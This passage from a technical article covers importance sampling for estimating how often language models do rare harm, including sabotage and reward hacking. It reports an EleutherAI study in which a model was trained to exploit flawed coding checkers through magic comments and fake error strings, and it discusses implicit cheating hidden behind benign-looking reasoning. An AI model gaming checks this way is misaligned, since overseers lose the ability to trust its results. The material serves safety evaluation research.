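In these tests the copy wrote the whole output. An evaluator could instead let it write only the opening and have the target continue, as Angell and colleagues did. Finding a surrogate for sabotage would be harder. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a step that the harm requires. If the event is that an agent gains elevated permissions and deletes data, the surrogate could reward issuing the delete command. Attempts without the permissions would also score well, but they would only waste samples, because the judge later counts them as harmless. A surrogate so narrow that it rewards only one style of sabotage does more damage, because the copy may learn to avoid the other styles, and the few examples of them that still appear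 will have very large weights.

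## Estimating and reducing the variance

A reweighted estimate can be right on average and still be far off in any one test. The error comes both from which prefixes the evaluator happened to draw and from what the target model happened to write after each one.

### More prefixes or more continuations

Let m now be the number of prefixes and K the number of continuations the target model writes from each. For a given prefix z, the share of harmful continuations averages r(z) and has a variance of r(z)(1 − r(z))/K. The weight multiplies that variance by w(z)². Adding the variation from one prefix to another gives

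variance of the estimate = (1/m) × [ Var(w r) + E(w² r(1 − r)) / K ]

where Var and E are taken over prefixes drawn from q. Extra continuations reduce only the continuation term, E(w² r(1 − r))/K. Extra prefixes reduce everything.

In the three-kind example, w × r is 0.0004 for the careless shortcut (b) and 0.0008 for planned sabotage (c). If the evaluator draws each half the time, Var(w × r) is 0.04 in a million and the continuation term at K = 1 is 4.4 in a million. These add up to a variance per trial of about 4.4 in a million. Plain sampling has a variance per trial of P(H)(1 − P(H)), or 600 in a million, so it needs about 135 times as many trials for the same precision.

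The table shows three ways of dividing 1,000 continuations in this example.

| Prefixes | Continuations from each | Standard error, as a share of P(H) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 11.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 11.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 15.3% |

If prefixes cost nothing, one continuation from each is the best choice. Otherwise, let A be the cost of producing and scoring a prefix and B the cost of running and judging a continuation. For a fixed total budget, the variance is lowest when

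K = √[ (A / B) × E(w² r(1 − r)) / Var(w r) ]

In the example, the ratio of E(w² r(1 − r)) to Var(w r) is 110, so K should be about 10 if prefixes and continuations cost the same. If a 20-token prefix costs a hundredth as much as the long programming task that follows it, K should be 1. If the prefix is a long sabotage trajectory that people have to review before the evaluator can use it, and it costs ten times as much as a continuation as a result, K should be about 33.

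The weights in a real test usually vary much more than the continuation rates do. The ratio is then roughly (1 − r)/r, and even unlimited continuations per prefix reduce the variance by a factor of only 1/r, which is five when the continuation rate r is 20%. Reducing the variance further requires more prefixes.

Continuations from the same prefix share its weight, so they are not independent observations of P(H). To estimate the variance, the evaluator should compute w times the harmful share for each of the m prefixes, then divide the variance of those numbers by m. Treating all 1,000 continuations in the table's last row as independent would give a standard error of about 11% instead of 15%.

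### Why long prefixes need so many samples

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, the number of samples needed grows like e^D. Here D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a rare event, it compares the proposal with the target's own outputs in which the event occurs. In a forced-prefix test,

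D = average of ln[ w(z) / P(H) ] over the target's own harmful runs

With plain sampling every weight is 1, so e^D is 1/P(H), or about 1,700 runs in the three-kind example. Forcing b and c equally often lowers e^D to about 7. But e^D is only the scale at which the estimate starts to work, and a standard error of 10% with this forcing takes about 1,200 trials.

D has two parts:

D = divergence of q from the prefixes of the target's harmful runs + average of ln(1/r(z)) over those runs

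A longer prefix can make the harm more certain, but that lowers the second part only until it reaches zero. The divergence between the prefix distributions keeps growing with each token on which they differ. At 0.1 nats per token, a 20-token prefix adds 2 nats and a 100-token prefix adds 10. Even if every prefix led to harm, the 100-token test would need about e¹⁰, or 22,000, samples. At 200 tokens it would need nearly 500 million. A difference of 0.1 nats is small: if the target chooses between two words 70% to 30% and the source chooses 50% to 50%, the divergence is already 0.08. (Having the target write a tenth of the prefixes itself limits the damage, because e^D is then at most ten times its value for plain sampling.)

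The threshold is approximate when the logarithms of the weights vary a lot. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) give an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. As the event gets rarer or the outputs get longer, the ratio of the estimate to P(H) converges to 1 if and only if w / (N × P(H)) shrinks towards zero for the target's typical harmful outputs. Here N is the number of samples, and the fraction is the amount one such output would add to the estimate, divided by the true rate. The sample is too small if a single typical case of harm would double the estimate.

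Beh and colleagues also prove that the raw harm rate in the test is at least e^(−D). A proposal with a small D therefore produces harm often, but one that produces harm often, like the villain's monologue, can have a very large D.

### Token ratios that look harmless

An evaluator can't judge a prefix one token at a time. Tian, Xie and Wei ran into this problem in reinforcement learning (*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, 2026). GRPO is a training method that samples several answers to the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. They trained on answers that the model had written up to 1,024 updates earlier, and weighted each token's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. With loose limits on these ratios, a 7-billion-parameter maths model improved at first and then collapsed.

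The warning sign was that a token in a below-average answer had become far less probable, for example one ten-thousandth as probable as before. Ignoring such tokens during training did not prevent the collapse, but ignoring the tokens after them did, even though the later tokens' own ratios were not tiny. Tian and colleagues explain that these later tokens followed a prefix the current model would hardly ever write. The prefix's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so one tiny factor stays in it for the rest of the answer.

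Forced prefixes have the same structure. Suppose the first token that commits the model to sabotage has a ratio of one in a million, and the next 99 tokens have ratios of 1 because they follow naturally from it. The weight is then one in a million, even though 99% of the ratios are 1. A smaller first ratio would increase the mismatch, without limit, and leave the other 99 ratios unchanged.

### Why the typical estimate is too low

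When the weights are very uneven, most tests underestimate P(H) and a few greatly overestimate it. These errors cancel out on average, but an evaluator who runs one test will probably get an underestimate.

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the problem with 100 coin flips. The sample comes from a fair coin, and the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity to estimate is the target's total probability, which is 1, so the estimate is the average weight. A sequence with 50 heads, the most common number for the fair coin, has a weight of 0.00016, while one with 70 heads has a weight of about 3,700.

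Sequences with at least 70 heads account for 55% of the average weight, but a sample of 1,000 has only about a 4% chance of containing one. More than four in five samples of this size give an estimate below 1. A single sequence with 70 heads adds 3.7 to the estimate.

The theorem also shows that if the sample is much smaller than e^D, and the logarithms of the weights do not vary too much, the estimate is very likely to be well below the true value. In a safety test, such an underestimate is dangerous because it makes the model look safer than it is.

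The estimated standard error gives little warning, because the evaluator computes it from the same sample. In the coin example, it stayed fairly small all the way up to a million samples, although the actual error was often much larger. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it. Since some problems need far more samples than others, a small estimated variance can't guarantee that the estimate is accurate. (The sample size in the proof is astronomically large, so this is an objection in principle. The coins show that the problem also occurs in practice.)

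The true variance can mislead in the other direction, by suggesting a much larger sample than is needed. In the coin example, a calculation based on variance suggests a sample of about 2.8 million, whereas e^D is about 3,700. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case in which the mean squared error is infinite but the divergence is finite. A few extreme weights dominate the variance but affect the divergence less, because it depends on their logarithms.

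### Checking the weights

Effective sample size is the most common check:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals N if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest. In the three-kind example, 500 trials with b and 500 with c have an effective sample size of about 600. The calculation uses only the weights, so a thousand plain runs have an effective sample size of 1,000 even if none of their outputs are harmful.

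The evaluator should therefore also compute it from the harmful trials alone. In the example there are about 10 harmful trials with b and 200 with c, and their effective sample size is 75. This version is directly related to the error:

(standard error / P(H))² ≈ 1 / (effective sample size of the harmful trials) − 1/N

With 75 effective harmful trials out of 1,000, the formula gives 11.1%, as before. If each prefix has several continuations, the evaluator multiplies each prefix's weight by the share of its continuations that are harmful and counts each prefix once. The check fails when the most important harmful outputs are missing from the sample. Yang and colleagues point out that the measured value can stay high while unobserved outputs make the true spread arbitrarily large.

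Because of problems like these, Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend checking the largest weight's share of the total, max(w) / Σ w. They suggest averaging this share over repeated samples and accepting the sample size once the average falls below a threshold such as 0.01. For estimating harm, the share can be calculated from the harmful trials alone. In the three-kind example, each harmful b trial contributes 0.02 of a total of 0.6, or 3.3%, so meeting the 0.01 threshold would take about three times as many trials.

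Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a case where their check fails. Suppose a source chooses uniformly among a million openings, while the target uses one favourite half the time and spreads the other half evenly over all million. In 10,000 draws, the source has a 99% chance of missing the favourite. If it does, every weight in the sample is 0.5, the largest is one ten-thousandth of the total, and the sample looks ideal. If the favourite leads to harm and the other openings are no more dangerous, the estimate then leaves out at least half of the target's harmful runs.

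The mean weight would reveal that problem, because the weights average 1 if the source can produce every opening the target can, and here they average 0.5. It also reveals many programming errors, such as a missing line break in the chat template or a temperature applied to only one of the two models. If the evaluator leaves out some openings on purpose, the weights should average the target's total probability for the remaining openings, which is 0.011 in the three-kind example. Unforced runs can confirm that figure if the remaining openings occur often enough to count.

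However, a low mean weight may be due to a mistake or just to very uneven weights, which typically produce a low average. A correct mean is not conclusive either, because harmless openings can supply nearly all of it. If harmful openings make up a thousandth of the target's openings, the test can miss them all and still have a mean weight of 0.999.

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) developed a more informative check in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*. They take the largest weights (the top 20% or the top 3√N, whichever is fewer) and fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the extreme values in a sample. Its shape parameter, k, measures how heavy the tail is. Below 0.5 the fitted distribution has a finite variance, and at 1 or above it does not even have a finite mean. Their rule of thumb for the sample size a reliable smoothed estimate needs is

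N ≈ 10^(1/(1 − k))

The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate depends on k, the shape parameter of a Pareto distribution fitted to the largest importance weights. It is 100 at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7 and ten billion at 0.9. "Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling" recommends distrusting the estimate if k exceeds 0.7, or 1 − 1/log₁₀ N if the number of samples, N, is below about 2,000. At k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many samples, instead of the usual four times.

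The check works even if the weights have a known maximum. In one test, Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a proposal that guaranteed bounded weights and raised the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024. By 128 dimensions, all but a few samples had weights of practically zero. At 1,024, the theoretical maximum was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, too far above any weight in the sample to offer practical protection. The fitted k rose above 0.7, which flagged the problem.

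For rare harm, the evaluator should fit the tail to w × h, which requires a reasonable number of harmful trials. Five are too few to show the tail's shape. The fit is also meaningless if there are only a few distinct weights, as in the three-kind example. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that the check could give a wrong result for a distribution like the one with a favourite opening, although in their simulations and applications they have seen this only with very small samples. None of these checks can detect harm that begins with openings the source never produced.

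### Capping the largest weights

The simplest way to stabilise an estimate is to replace every weight above some limit c with c:

estimate = (1/N) Σ min(wᵢ, c) hᵢ

Ozolcer and Bae capped the weights at 50 in their study of the health coach, which affected at most 0.29% of them. A common rule sets the limit c to √N times the average weight, so the limit rises as the sample grows. Capping always lowers the expected estimate, because it reduces the contribution of openings that the source produces too rarely.

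If the evaluator in the three-kind example caps the weights at 0.01, the weight of b halves, the expected estimate falls from 0.0006 to 0.0005, and the variance per trial falls by about 65%. With 100 trials, the cap reduces the typical total error (the root mean square) from 35% of P(H) to 27%. With 1,000 trials, it raises the error from 11% to 18%, because the bias does not shrink as the sample grows. Since the capped estimate is too low on average, it is a poor basis for claiming that a model is safe. For rare harm, capping is most useful when the evaluator wants a stable, low estimate to show that the rate is at least a certain size.

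Vehtari and colleagues reduce the bias by smoothing the largest weights instead of cutting them all to the same value. If M weights lie above a cut-off u, the j-th smallest of them becomes

u + (s/k) × [ (1 − (j − ½)/M)^(−k) − 1 ]

where s and k are the scale and shape of the fitted tail. No smoothed weight may exceed the largest original one. In their experiments, smoothing had lower error than capping in all but one case. It helps with rare harm when the harmful trials include enough large weights to fit the tail and k is below 0.7. Above that, the bias dominates and the standard error no longer reflects the true error.

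### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Self-normalisation replaces the number of trials with the sum of the weights:

estimate = Σ wᵢ hᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The division cancels any factor common to all the weights, so it removes a steady scoring error if all the prefixes have the same length. It also removes an unknown constant, such as the share of prefixes that survived a selection step, if the evaluator knows each prefix's relative chance of surviving.

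The self-normalised estimator has a small bias, needs a proposal that also covers harmless openings, and is limited in precision. With an ideal proposal, the ordinary estimator has no error. The self-normalised one also has to estimate the sum of the weights, most of which comes from harmless openings. Even with the best possible proposal, its standard error in a large sample is about 2/√N times P(H), or 6% of P(H) with 1,000 trials. For rare harm, it is therefore worth using mainly when the weights contain an unknown common factor.

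### Weighting each step separately

If the source wrote an agent's whole trajectory, the evaluator can weight a harmful act by the ratios up to that act and ignore the rest. Precup and colleagues introduced this method in reinforcement learning. Let hᵢₜ be 1 if the first harm in trial i happens at step t, and 0 otherwise. Then

estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ hᵢₜ × Π [ p(aⱼ | history) / q(aⱼ | history) ], with the product over steps j = 1 to t

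Leaving out the ratios for steps after the harm causes no bias, because those ratios average 1 whatever came before them, provided the source can take every action the target can. If the logarithm of each step's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the harm happens at step 10 of 50, leaving them out reduces the factor by which uneven weights increase the variance from about 90 to about 2.5.

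The method helps with rare harm when the harm happens early and the judge can identify the step. It doesn't help when the harm comes at the end of a trajectory, or in an ordinary forced-prefix test, where the ratios after the prefix are already 1. The product of ratios has to include every step up to the harm. Using only the harmful step's ratio would repeat the mistake that made GRPO unstable, because it would ignore how unlikely the target was to reach that step.

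### Adding a predicted continuation rate

A doubly robust estimator combines the weighted results with a prediction of r(z), which could come from a classifier that reads the prefix. Let g(z) be the prediction and r̂ᵢ the measured share of harmful continuations from prefix zᵢ. The evaluator averages the predictions over n unforced openings z′ from the target model, then uses the forced trials to correct them:

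estimate = (1/n) Σ g(z′ⱼ) + (1/m) Σ w(zᵢ) [ r̂ᵢ − g(zᵢ) ]

The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. The evaluator has to train the predictor on separate trials, or the predictor will partly fit the noise it is supposed to help remove. The estimate can be negative if the predictions are too high and few trials end in harm.

Ozolcer and Bae used an estimator of this form for user ratings, and could average the predictions directly over the coach's eight options. An evaluator of a language model has to sample the openings, and the dangerous ones are rare. In the three-kind example, suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 forced trials and averages perfect predictions over 100,000 unforced openings. The variance is still about 36% higher than without predictions, because so few of the unforced openings are planned sabotage.

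For rare harm it is better to draw the extra openings from the proposal, too, and replace the first sum with (1/n) Σ w(z′ⱼ) g(z′ⱼ). The evaluator scores these openings but doesn't continue them, so they are cheap if the task is long. This version loses the protection against wrong weights. With perfect predictions, its variance is

Var(w r) / n + E(w² r(1 − r)) / (mK)

The predictions therefore reduce the error from the choice of prefixes, but not the error from the randomness of the continuations. They are most useful when the evaluator can continue only a few prefixes, many times each. With 10 prefixes and 100 continuations from each, the standard error in the three-kind example is 15.3%. Scoring another 1,000 prefixes with a perfect predictor would reduce this to 11.1%, the same as continuing 1,000 separate prefixes once each. A real predictor would reduce it less, and one trained without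 any examples of successful sabotage may not reduce it at all.

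## Harm reached by routes the prefixes miss

Checks on the weights can only assess the openings a test has drawn. If the target model usually reaches the harm by another kind of route, such as an accidental slip instead of a deliberate plan, the estimate will be far too low, and the checks may not show it. Missed routes spoiled the early estimates in the most direct test of the method so far, a 2026 study in which EleutherAI compared forced-prefix estimates with measured rates of cheating on programming problems.

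### The coding problems and the donor model

The problems come from djinn, a library in which every problem has an automatic checker with a deliberate flaw. One checker skips its tests if the submitted code contains a certain phrase in a comment. Another accepts the text "ERROR_CODE_42" as a correct answer. Each problem statement includes a hint that a model could use to work out the flaw. A secure checker also tests every solution, and a program counts as an exploit if it passes the flawed checker but fails the secure one. The team kept only problems that an older model, DeepSeek V3, could not solve.

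The team wanted to follow a model as it learned to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes how Alibaba's Qwen 3 models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly under reinforcement learning, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Fine-tuning on examples worked better, at least with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. After such training, GPT-OSS-20b used unfamiliar kinds of exploit without being asked in about 25% of cases, compared with under 5% for Qwen 3 32B. For the 2026 study, the team therefore fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on 14 kinds of exploit, saved checkpoints along the way, and tested each on 10 other kinds. Each checkpoint is a separate target model with its own P(H).

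The prefixes came from a second copy of GPT-OSS-20b, called the donor. The team fine-tuned it on examples of the 10 test exploits that went straight from the problem to the cheating solution, with no reasoning in between. They hoped the donor would therefore still reason in a style natural to the target. When the donor then reasoned before answering, its reasoning usually showed an intention to exploit the checker. The team forced the first words of this reasoning on the target and let it finish the reasoning and the program. They call this technique reasoning interpolation.

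They compared the donor with two other sources. One was a fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B, from a different model family. The other was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received the problem and a successful exploit, then wrote plausible reasoning that led to the exploit. The Qwen model rarely mentioned an exploit until at least halfway through its reasoning, so they used a language model to find where the exploit came up and started the prefix there.

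The table shows the average log-probability of the prefixes under the first checkpoint, and how often the checkpoint went on to use an exploit.

| Source of the prefix | 5 words | 10 words | 45 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS donor: log-probability | −15.8 | −30.9 | −86.9 | −145.9 |
| GPT-OSS donor: exploit rate | 4.1% | 4.1% | 13.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen model: log-probability | −44.5 | −60.4 | −147.8 | −264.9 |
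| Qwen model: exploit rate | 3.8% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Claude: log-probability | −28.8 | −39.0 | −127.3 | −327.9 |
| Claude: exploit rate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The donor's prefixes were the best at every length on both measures. At five words, the Qwen prefixes led to exploits almost as often, but their log-probability under the target was 28.7 lower, so a typical one was about three trillion times less likely. Part of that gap may be because the Qwen prefixes began mid-thought. Claude's prefixes sounded relevant to the problem but seldom changed what the target did.

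EleutherAI contrasts its donor with two gradient-based methods, ITGIS and MHIS, which search for inputs that trigger a single token. The donor instead supplies reasoning that leads to a whole program. EleutherAI credits ITGIS and MHIS to Roger and Grosse, but they are the two importance-sampling methods of Wu and Hilton.

### Estimates against measured rates

The team measured the true rates by running each checkpoint without a prefix. They ran each of the first five checkpoints 64 times per problem. The last three cheated often, so three runs per problem were enough.

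| Checkpoint | Forced-prefix estimate | Measured rate | Measured rate ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 97,000 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 60 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 90,000 |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 | 35 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

(The last column follows from the two rates. The study's own ratios put the gap ten times higher at checkpoints 6 and 25, which doesn't fit the rates printed beside them.)

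At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate is rough because it comes from only two exploits in around 10,000 attempts, but its uncertainty is less than a factor of ten. If the estimate had been right, the chance of seeing even one exploit in those attempts would have been about 1 in 30,000.

The estimates became accurate to within a few-fold only when exploits were common enough to count directly. Three of them exceed 1, the maximum for a probability, which can happen because a few large weights can push the estimator's average arbitrarily high. Three overestimates in a row could also result from a scoring error that made the weights too large. The early estimates were also unstable. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of a thousand while the measured rate rose by half. Each early estimate depended mainly on one to ten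 successful exploits with very uneven weights.

Four kinds of exploit, covering 62 problems, did not appear in unforced runs until checkpoint 25. Their estimated rate at that checkpoint was 8.1 × 10⁻⁴, close to the measured 9.9 × 10⁻⁴. This agreement is encouraging, but it is little evidence about how accurate the estimates are for rarer harm. Estimates for earlier checkpoints ranged from 1.7 × 10⁻¹² to 7.4 × 10⁻⁵. All of them are compatible with the zero exploits seen in about 4,000 runs per checkpoint, because that result rules out only rates above roughly 7.5 × 10⁻⁴.

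### Accidental exploits

Even the five-word forced prefixes raised the exploit rate at the first checkpoint from 0.03% to about 4%. If they had raised it evenly across all the ways the target cheats, the weights of the harmful trials would have averaged about 0.007. The actual average was less than one ten-millionth, so the target almost never cheated in the way the prefixes suggested.

To find out what it did instead, the team searched the reasoning behind the unforced exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

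| Checkpoint | Unforced exploits | Median position of the first such word | Share with no such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 98.9% of the way through | 75% |
| 15 | 56 | 74.0% | 62.5% |
| 44 | 192 | 41.0% | 16.7% |

At the earlier checkpoints, the target mostly reasoned about the problem normally and happened to write code that exploited the checker. The hints may have contributed to this. The team disguised them as specifications, logs or error messages, so a model could use an exploit while reasoning as though it were following the specification. The donor's prefixes referred to exploiting the checker from the start, so they produced deliberate cheating and missed accidental exploits.

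A keyword search can't establish what a model intends. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* describes implicit reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole while its written reasoning looks benign. Some of the exploits that EleutherAI calls accidental could be implicit reward hacking. The distinction doesn't affect the estimate, because openings that announce a plan would miss both accidental exploits and hidden cheating.

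Even deliberate cheating was hard to reach with short prefixes. At checkpoint 44, where the reasoning for most exploits did mention the exploit, the first mention typically came 41% of the way through. So even a model that often cheats on purpose rarely mentions an exploit in its first five words. Imitating a natural case would take a prefix of hundreds of words, which would make the weights far too uneven to use.

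In principle, the estimator could still have been right on average, because a language model sampled without truncation gives every opening some probability. The donor could therefore have begun with ordinary reasoning that led to an accidental exploit. But it rarely did, and the team had kept only reasoning that ended in the donor using an exploit, usually deliberately.

### Using the trend as a warning

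The team also tested whether a rising estimate gives early warning that a model will learn to cheat. For each kind of exploit, they fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the model would ever use that exploit in more than 10% of attempts. They scored these predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploit that passed 10% has a steeper slope than a randomly chosen one that did not.

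Using the earliest checkpoints, the AUC was 0.90 with the donor's prefixes, 0.63 with Qwen's, and 0.27 with Claude's. Adding one more checkpoint raised these to 1.00, 0.82, and 0.52. Tracking the log-probability of example exploits did no better than guessing.

The perfect score comes from 16 cases. In six of them, the model's cheating rate passed 10%. Of the other ten, eight came from a control model trained on unrelated data, which never learned to cheat, and only two came from the model trained to cheat. An AUC of 1.00 means that all 60 pairings of a positive and a negative case came out in the right order, but 48 of them compare a model trained to cheat with one that was not. EleutherAI considers this comparison much easier than the real task of predicting whether a single reinforcement learning run will produce cheating, possibly of a kind nobody is monitoring. The team also chose the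 10% threshold arbitrarily and tried no others.

The slope of the estimate may be a useful signal because it follows the growth of deliberate cheating, which later became the main route to the harm. A monitor could use the slope even though the estimate on any given day is wrong by orders of magnitude, but it would not help with a harm that stays accidental.

### Why a missed route is invisible

Yang and colleagues use "coverage" to mean how well the proposal preserves the relative frequencies of the target's harmful outputs. With ideal coverage, the proposal makes every harmful output more common by the same factor. The donor made deliberate exploits far more common but probably didn't increase accidental ones as much.

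In the three-kind example, P(H) rises to about 0.0016 if normal-looking openings (a) lead to harm once in a thousand runs, but a test of only careless shortcuts (b) and planned sabotage (c) still gives about 0.0006. With 1,000 trials, the standard error is 11% and the 95% interval runs from about 0.00047 to 0.00073, so the true rate is more than twice the upper end. Running 100,000 trials would make the interval ten times narrower around the same wrong estimate. Harm from (a) also doesn't change the effective sample size or the average weight, which is still 0.011, as it should be if the evaluator left out (a) on purpose.

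Including *a* in the test does not help much if it appears too seldom. Suppose the proposal uses *a* once in a thousand trials and divides the rest between *b* and *c*. The estimator is then unbiased, but a harmful trial that opens with *a* occurs only once in a million trials. A test of 1,000 trials therefore has a 99.9% chance of containing none and returning about 0.0006. In the remaining 0.1% of tests, one such trial, with its weight of 989, raises the estimate to about 0.99. The estimates average to the correct value, 0.0016, over all possible tests, but no single test is likely to return anything close to it.

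*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) demonstrates the same problem with neural samplers, which are networks trained to draw from a complicated distribution. The target distribution had eight separate clusters, and the sampler reproduced one of them exactly. It missed 87% of the probability, yet its effective sample size was between 98% and nearly 100% of the maximum. Samplers that had learned two of the eight clusters through ordinary training scored between 91% and 97% while missing at least 78% of the probability. A sampler that fits part of the target very well has nearly constant weights, which produce a high effective sample size. Low values mostly indicate samplers that often draw from regions where the target has little probability.

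Coverage can also fail visibly. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a small exploratory study, trained a half-billion-parameter model on a word game and tried to evaluate new versions of it from logged games. Coverage collapsed for every version the study had confirmed to be cheating. The author treats the collapse as a useful warning and would first directly test versions where it occurs. A forced-prefix test that misses a route entirely doesn't produce this warning.

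### Finding missed routes

Evaluators can reduce the risk by drawing prefixes from several sources that differ in how they lead to harm. If source j supplies a share aⱼ of the prefixes, with probabilities qⱼ, the weight becomes

w(z) = p(z | x) / [ a₁q₁(z | x) + a₂q₂(z | x) + … ]

The evaluator has to score each prefix under every source, as when the target writes some of the prefixes, but a route needs good coverage from only one source. With three sources in equal shares, the average squared weighted result is at most three times what the best source would give alone. In the coding study, a second donor trained on hasty but honest solutions might have covered some of the accidental exploits.

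Adding sources helps only if they differ from one another. Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, point out that several proposals can sample the same region while the weights look well balanced. They introduce an effective number of proposals, which is lower than the actual number when proposals are similar. Three donors trained on different exploits could all begin by remarking that the checker looks flawed, and would then count as little more than one. An evaluator can check for this overlap by having each source score the harmful openings the others wrote. A source adds little if it gives those openings about the same probability as its own.

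Unforced runs can expose a missed route because the target generates its own openings. In the three-kind example, 5,000 unforced runs would produce about eight harmful outputs, while the estimate of 0.0006 predicts three. If the estimate were right, the chance of seeing eight or more would be only about 1%. But this check is weak for very rare harm. If the estimate is one in ten million and 10,000 unforced runs contain no harm, a missed route could still bring the true rate to 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the estimate.

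When unforced runs do contain harmful outputs, the evaluator can learn more from them by computing how likely the proposal was to write their openings. The variance of the estimate depends on the average over q of w²H, where H is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. A test that misses the largest weights badly underestimates this average. However, one factor of p/q in w² can be used to change the distribution over which the average is taken:

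Σ q × (p/q)² × H = Σ p × (p/q) × H

The average of w²H over the proposal equals the average of wH over the target, so the evaluator can estimate it from unforced runs by adding up the weights of the harmful runs and dividing by the total number of runs. Harmful openings that the proposal would almost never produce appear in these unforced runs at their natural frequency.

In the version of the example where the proposal uses the opening *a* once in a thousand trials, about 62% of the target's harmful runs open with *a*, and each has a weight of 989. The average of wH over unforced runs is therefore about 0.98. For a test with 1,000 trials, the standard error is √(0.98/1,000), or 0.031, which is about 20 times P(H). The standard error estimated from the test's own results would usually be about 0.00007. A handful of harmful unforced runs is enough to reveal the problem, since most of them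 would have a weight of 989.

Individual weights are informative even when there are too few harmful runs for a good average. Every weight in plain sampling is 1, so a weight above 1 on a harmful output means the forced-prefix test covers that part of the harm less well than plain sampling would. The weight is infinite if the proposal could never have written the opening. The 56 unforced exploits at checkpoint 15 are the kind of sample this check needs. An evaluator without any harmful runs from the target could use incidents from deployment or outputs from an earlier version of the model. Their average weight would mean little because they aren't a random sample of the target's own harm, but a very large weight would still point to a possible gap. To confirm the gap, the evaluator would have to check that the target can do harm after that opening.

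Another safeguard is to test the method on harm that is common enough to count, but it must be the same kind of harm, reached in the same way. An evaluator who validated the donor's prefixes at checkpoint 44 would have found an estimate within a factor of six of the measured rate. That would not have shown whether the estimate was accurate at checkpoint 1, because the model's main route to cheating changed between the two checkpoints. Angell and colleagues' estimates closely matched plain sampling, but they tested single requests that the model answered without reasoning. Their result is weak evidence about long agent tasks, because an agent can damage a project without deciding to, while a harmful answer to a harmful request probably has to begin with the model agreeing to help.

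### A lower bound with almost no assumptions

Poor coverage makes a low estimate worthless as reassurance. A high estimate is still evidence of harm. The estimator is never negative, and its average is at most P(H), even if the proposal misses some routes completely. By Markov's inequality, such an estimate can rarely be much larger than P(H). Suppose it exceeded 20 × P(H) in more than one test in 20. Those tests alone would raise its average above P(H), which is impossible. Hence

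P(H) ≥ estimate / 20, with at least 95% confidence

This holds for any number of trials, however uneven the weights are and however bad the proposal is. Unlike the bound for a fixed list of strings, it also counts wordings that the test did not draw. At checkpoint 1 in the coding study, it would give 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is correct but too low to be useful. At checkpoint 76, the estimate of 1.4 is impossible because a rate cannot exceed 1, but one twentieth of it is 0.07, a sensible lower bound given the measured rate of 0.35.

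Dividing by 20 gives a needlessly low bound if the weights don't vary too much. The evaluator can instead split the trials into k independent groups and estimate P(H) from each. The chance that all k estimates exceed c × P(H) is at most 1/cᵏ. With five groups, c = 1.82 makes this limit 5%, so the smallest of the five estimates divided by 1.82 is also a 95% lower bound. In the original three-kind example with 1,000 trials, this typically gives about 0.00023, compared with 0.00003 from dividing by 20. Splitting gives a weaker bound when a few trials dominate, because a group without any of them has a very low estimate. The evaluator has to choose the number of groups before seeing the results.

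The bound requires exact weights. A steady scoring error of 0.01 nats per token could make them about 150 times too large over 500 tokens, and the bound could then be far above the true rate. The bound is also invalid if the judge counts harmless outputs as harmful. Capping the weights is safe because it can only lower the estimator's average, but dividing by the sum of the weights can raise that average above P(H). An evaluator who tries five sources and reports the highest estimate should divide it by 100 instead of 20.

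Markov's inequality gives no upper bound on P(H), because the estimate can be close to zero however large P(H) is. Only the unforced runs provide an upper bound on how much a missed route could add to P(H).

### The propensity bound

Chowdhury, Schwettmann and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced another lower bound in 2025, in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. They use it to search for prompts that make a model misbehave. With full coverage, P(H) equals the raw rate of harm in the test, Q(H), times the average weight among the harmful trials. A geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary average, so

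P(H) ≥ Q(H) × geometric mean of the weights among the harmful trials

In the three-kind example, Q(H) is 0.21 and the geometric mean is about 0.0022, so the lower bound is 0.00047. Routes b and c actually contribute 0.0006. The geometric mean depends on the logarithms of the weights, so a single huge weight has little effect on it. Very small weights pull it down, which is the safe direction for a lower bound.

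The propensity bound applies the same inequality to a judge's score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, use it in this form:

B(x) = average over y drawn from q of [ λ S(x, y) + ln p(y | x) − ln q(y | x) ]

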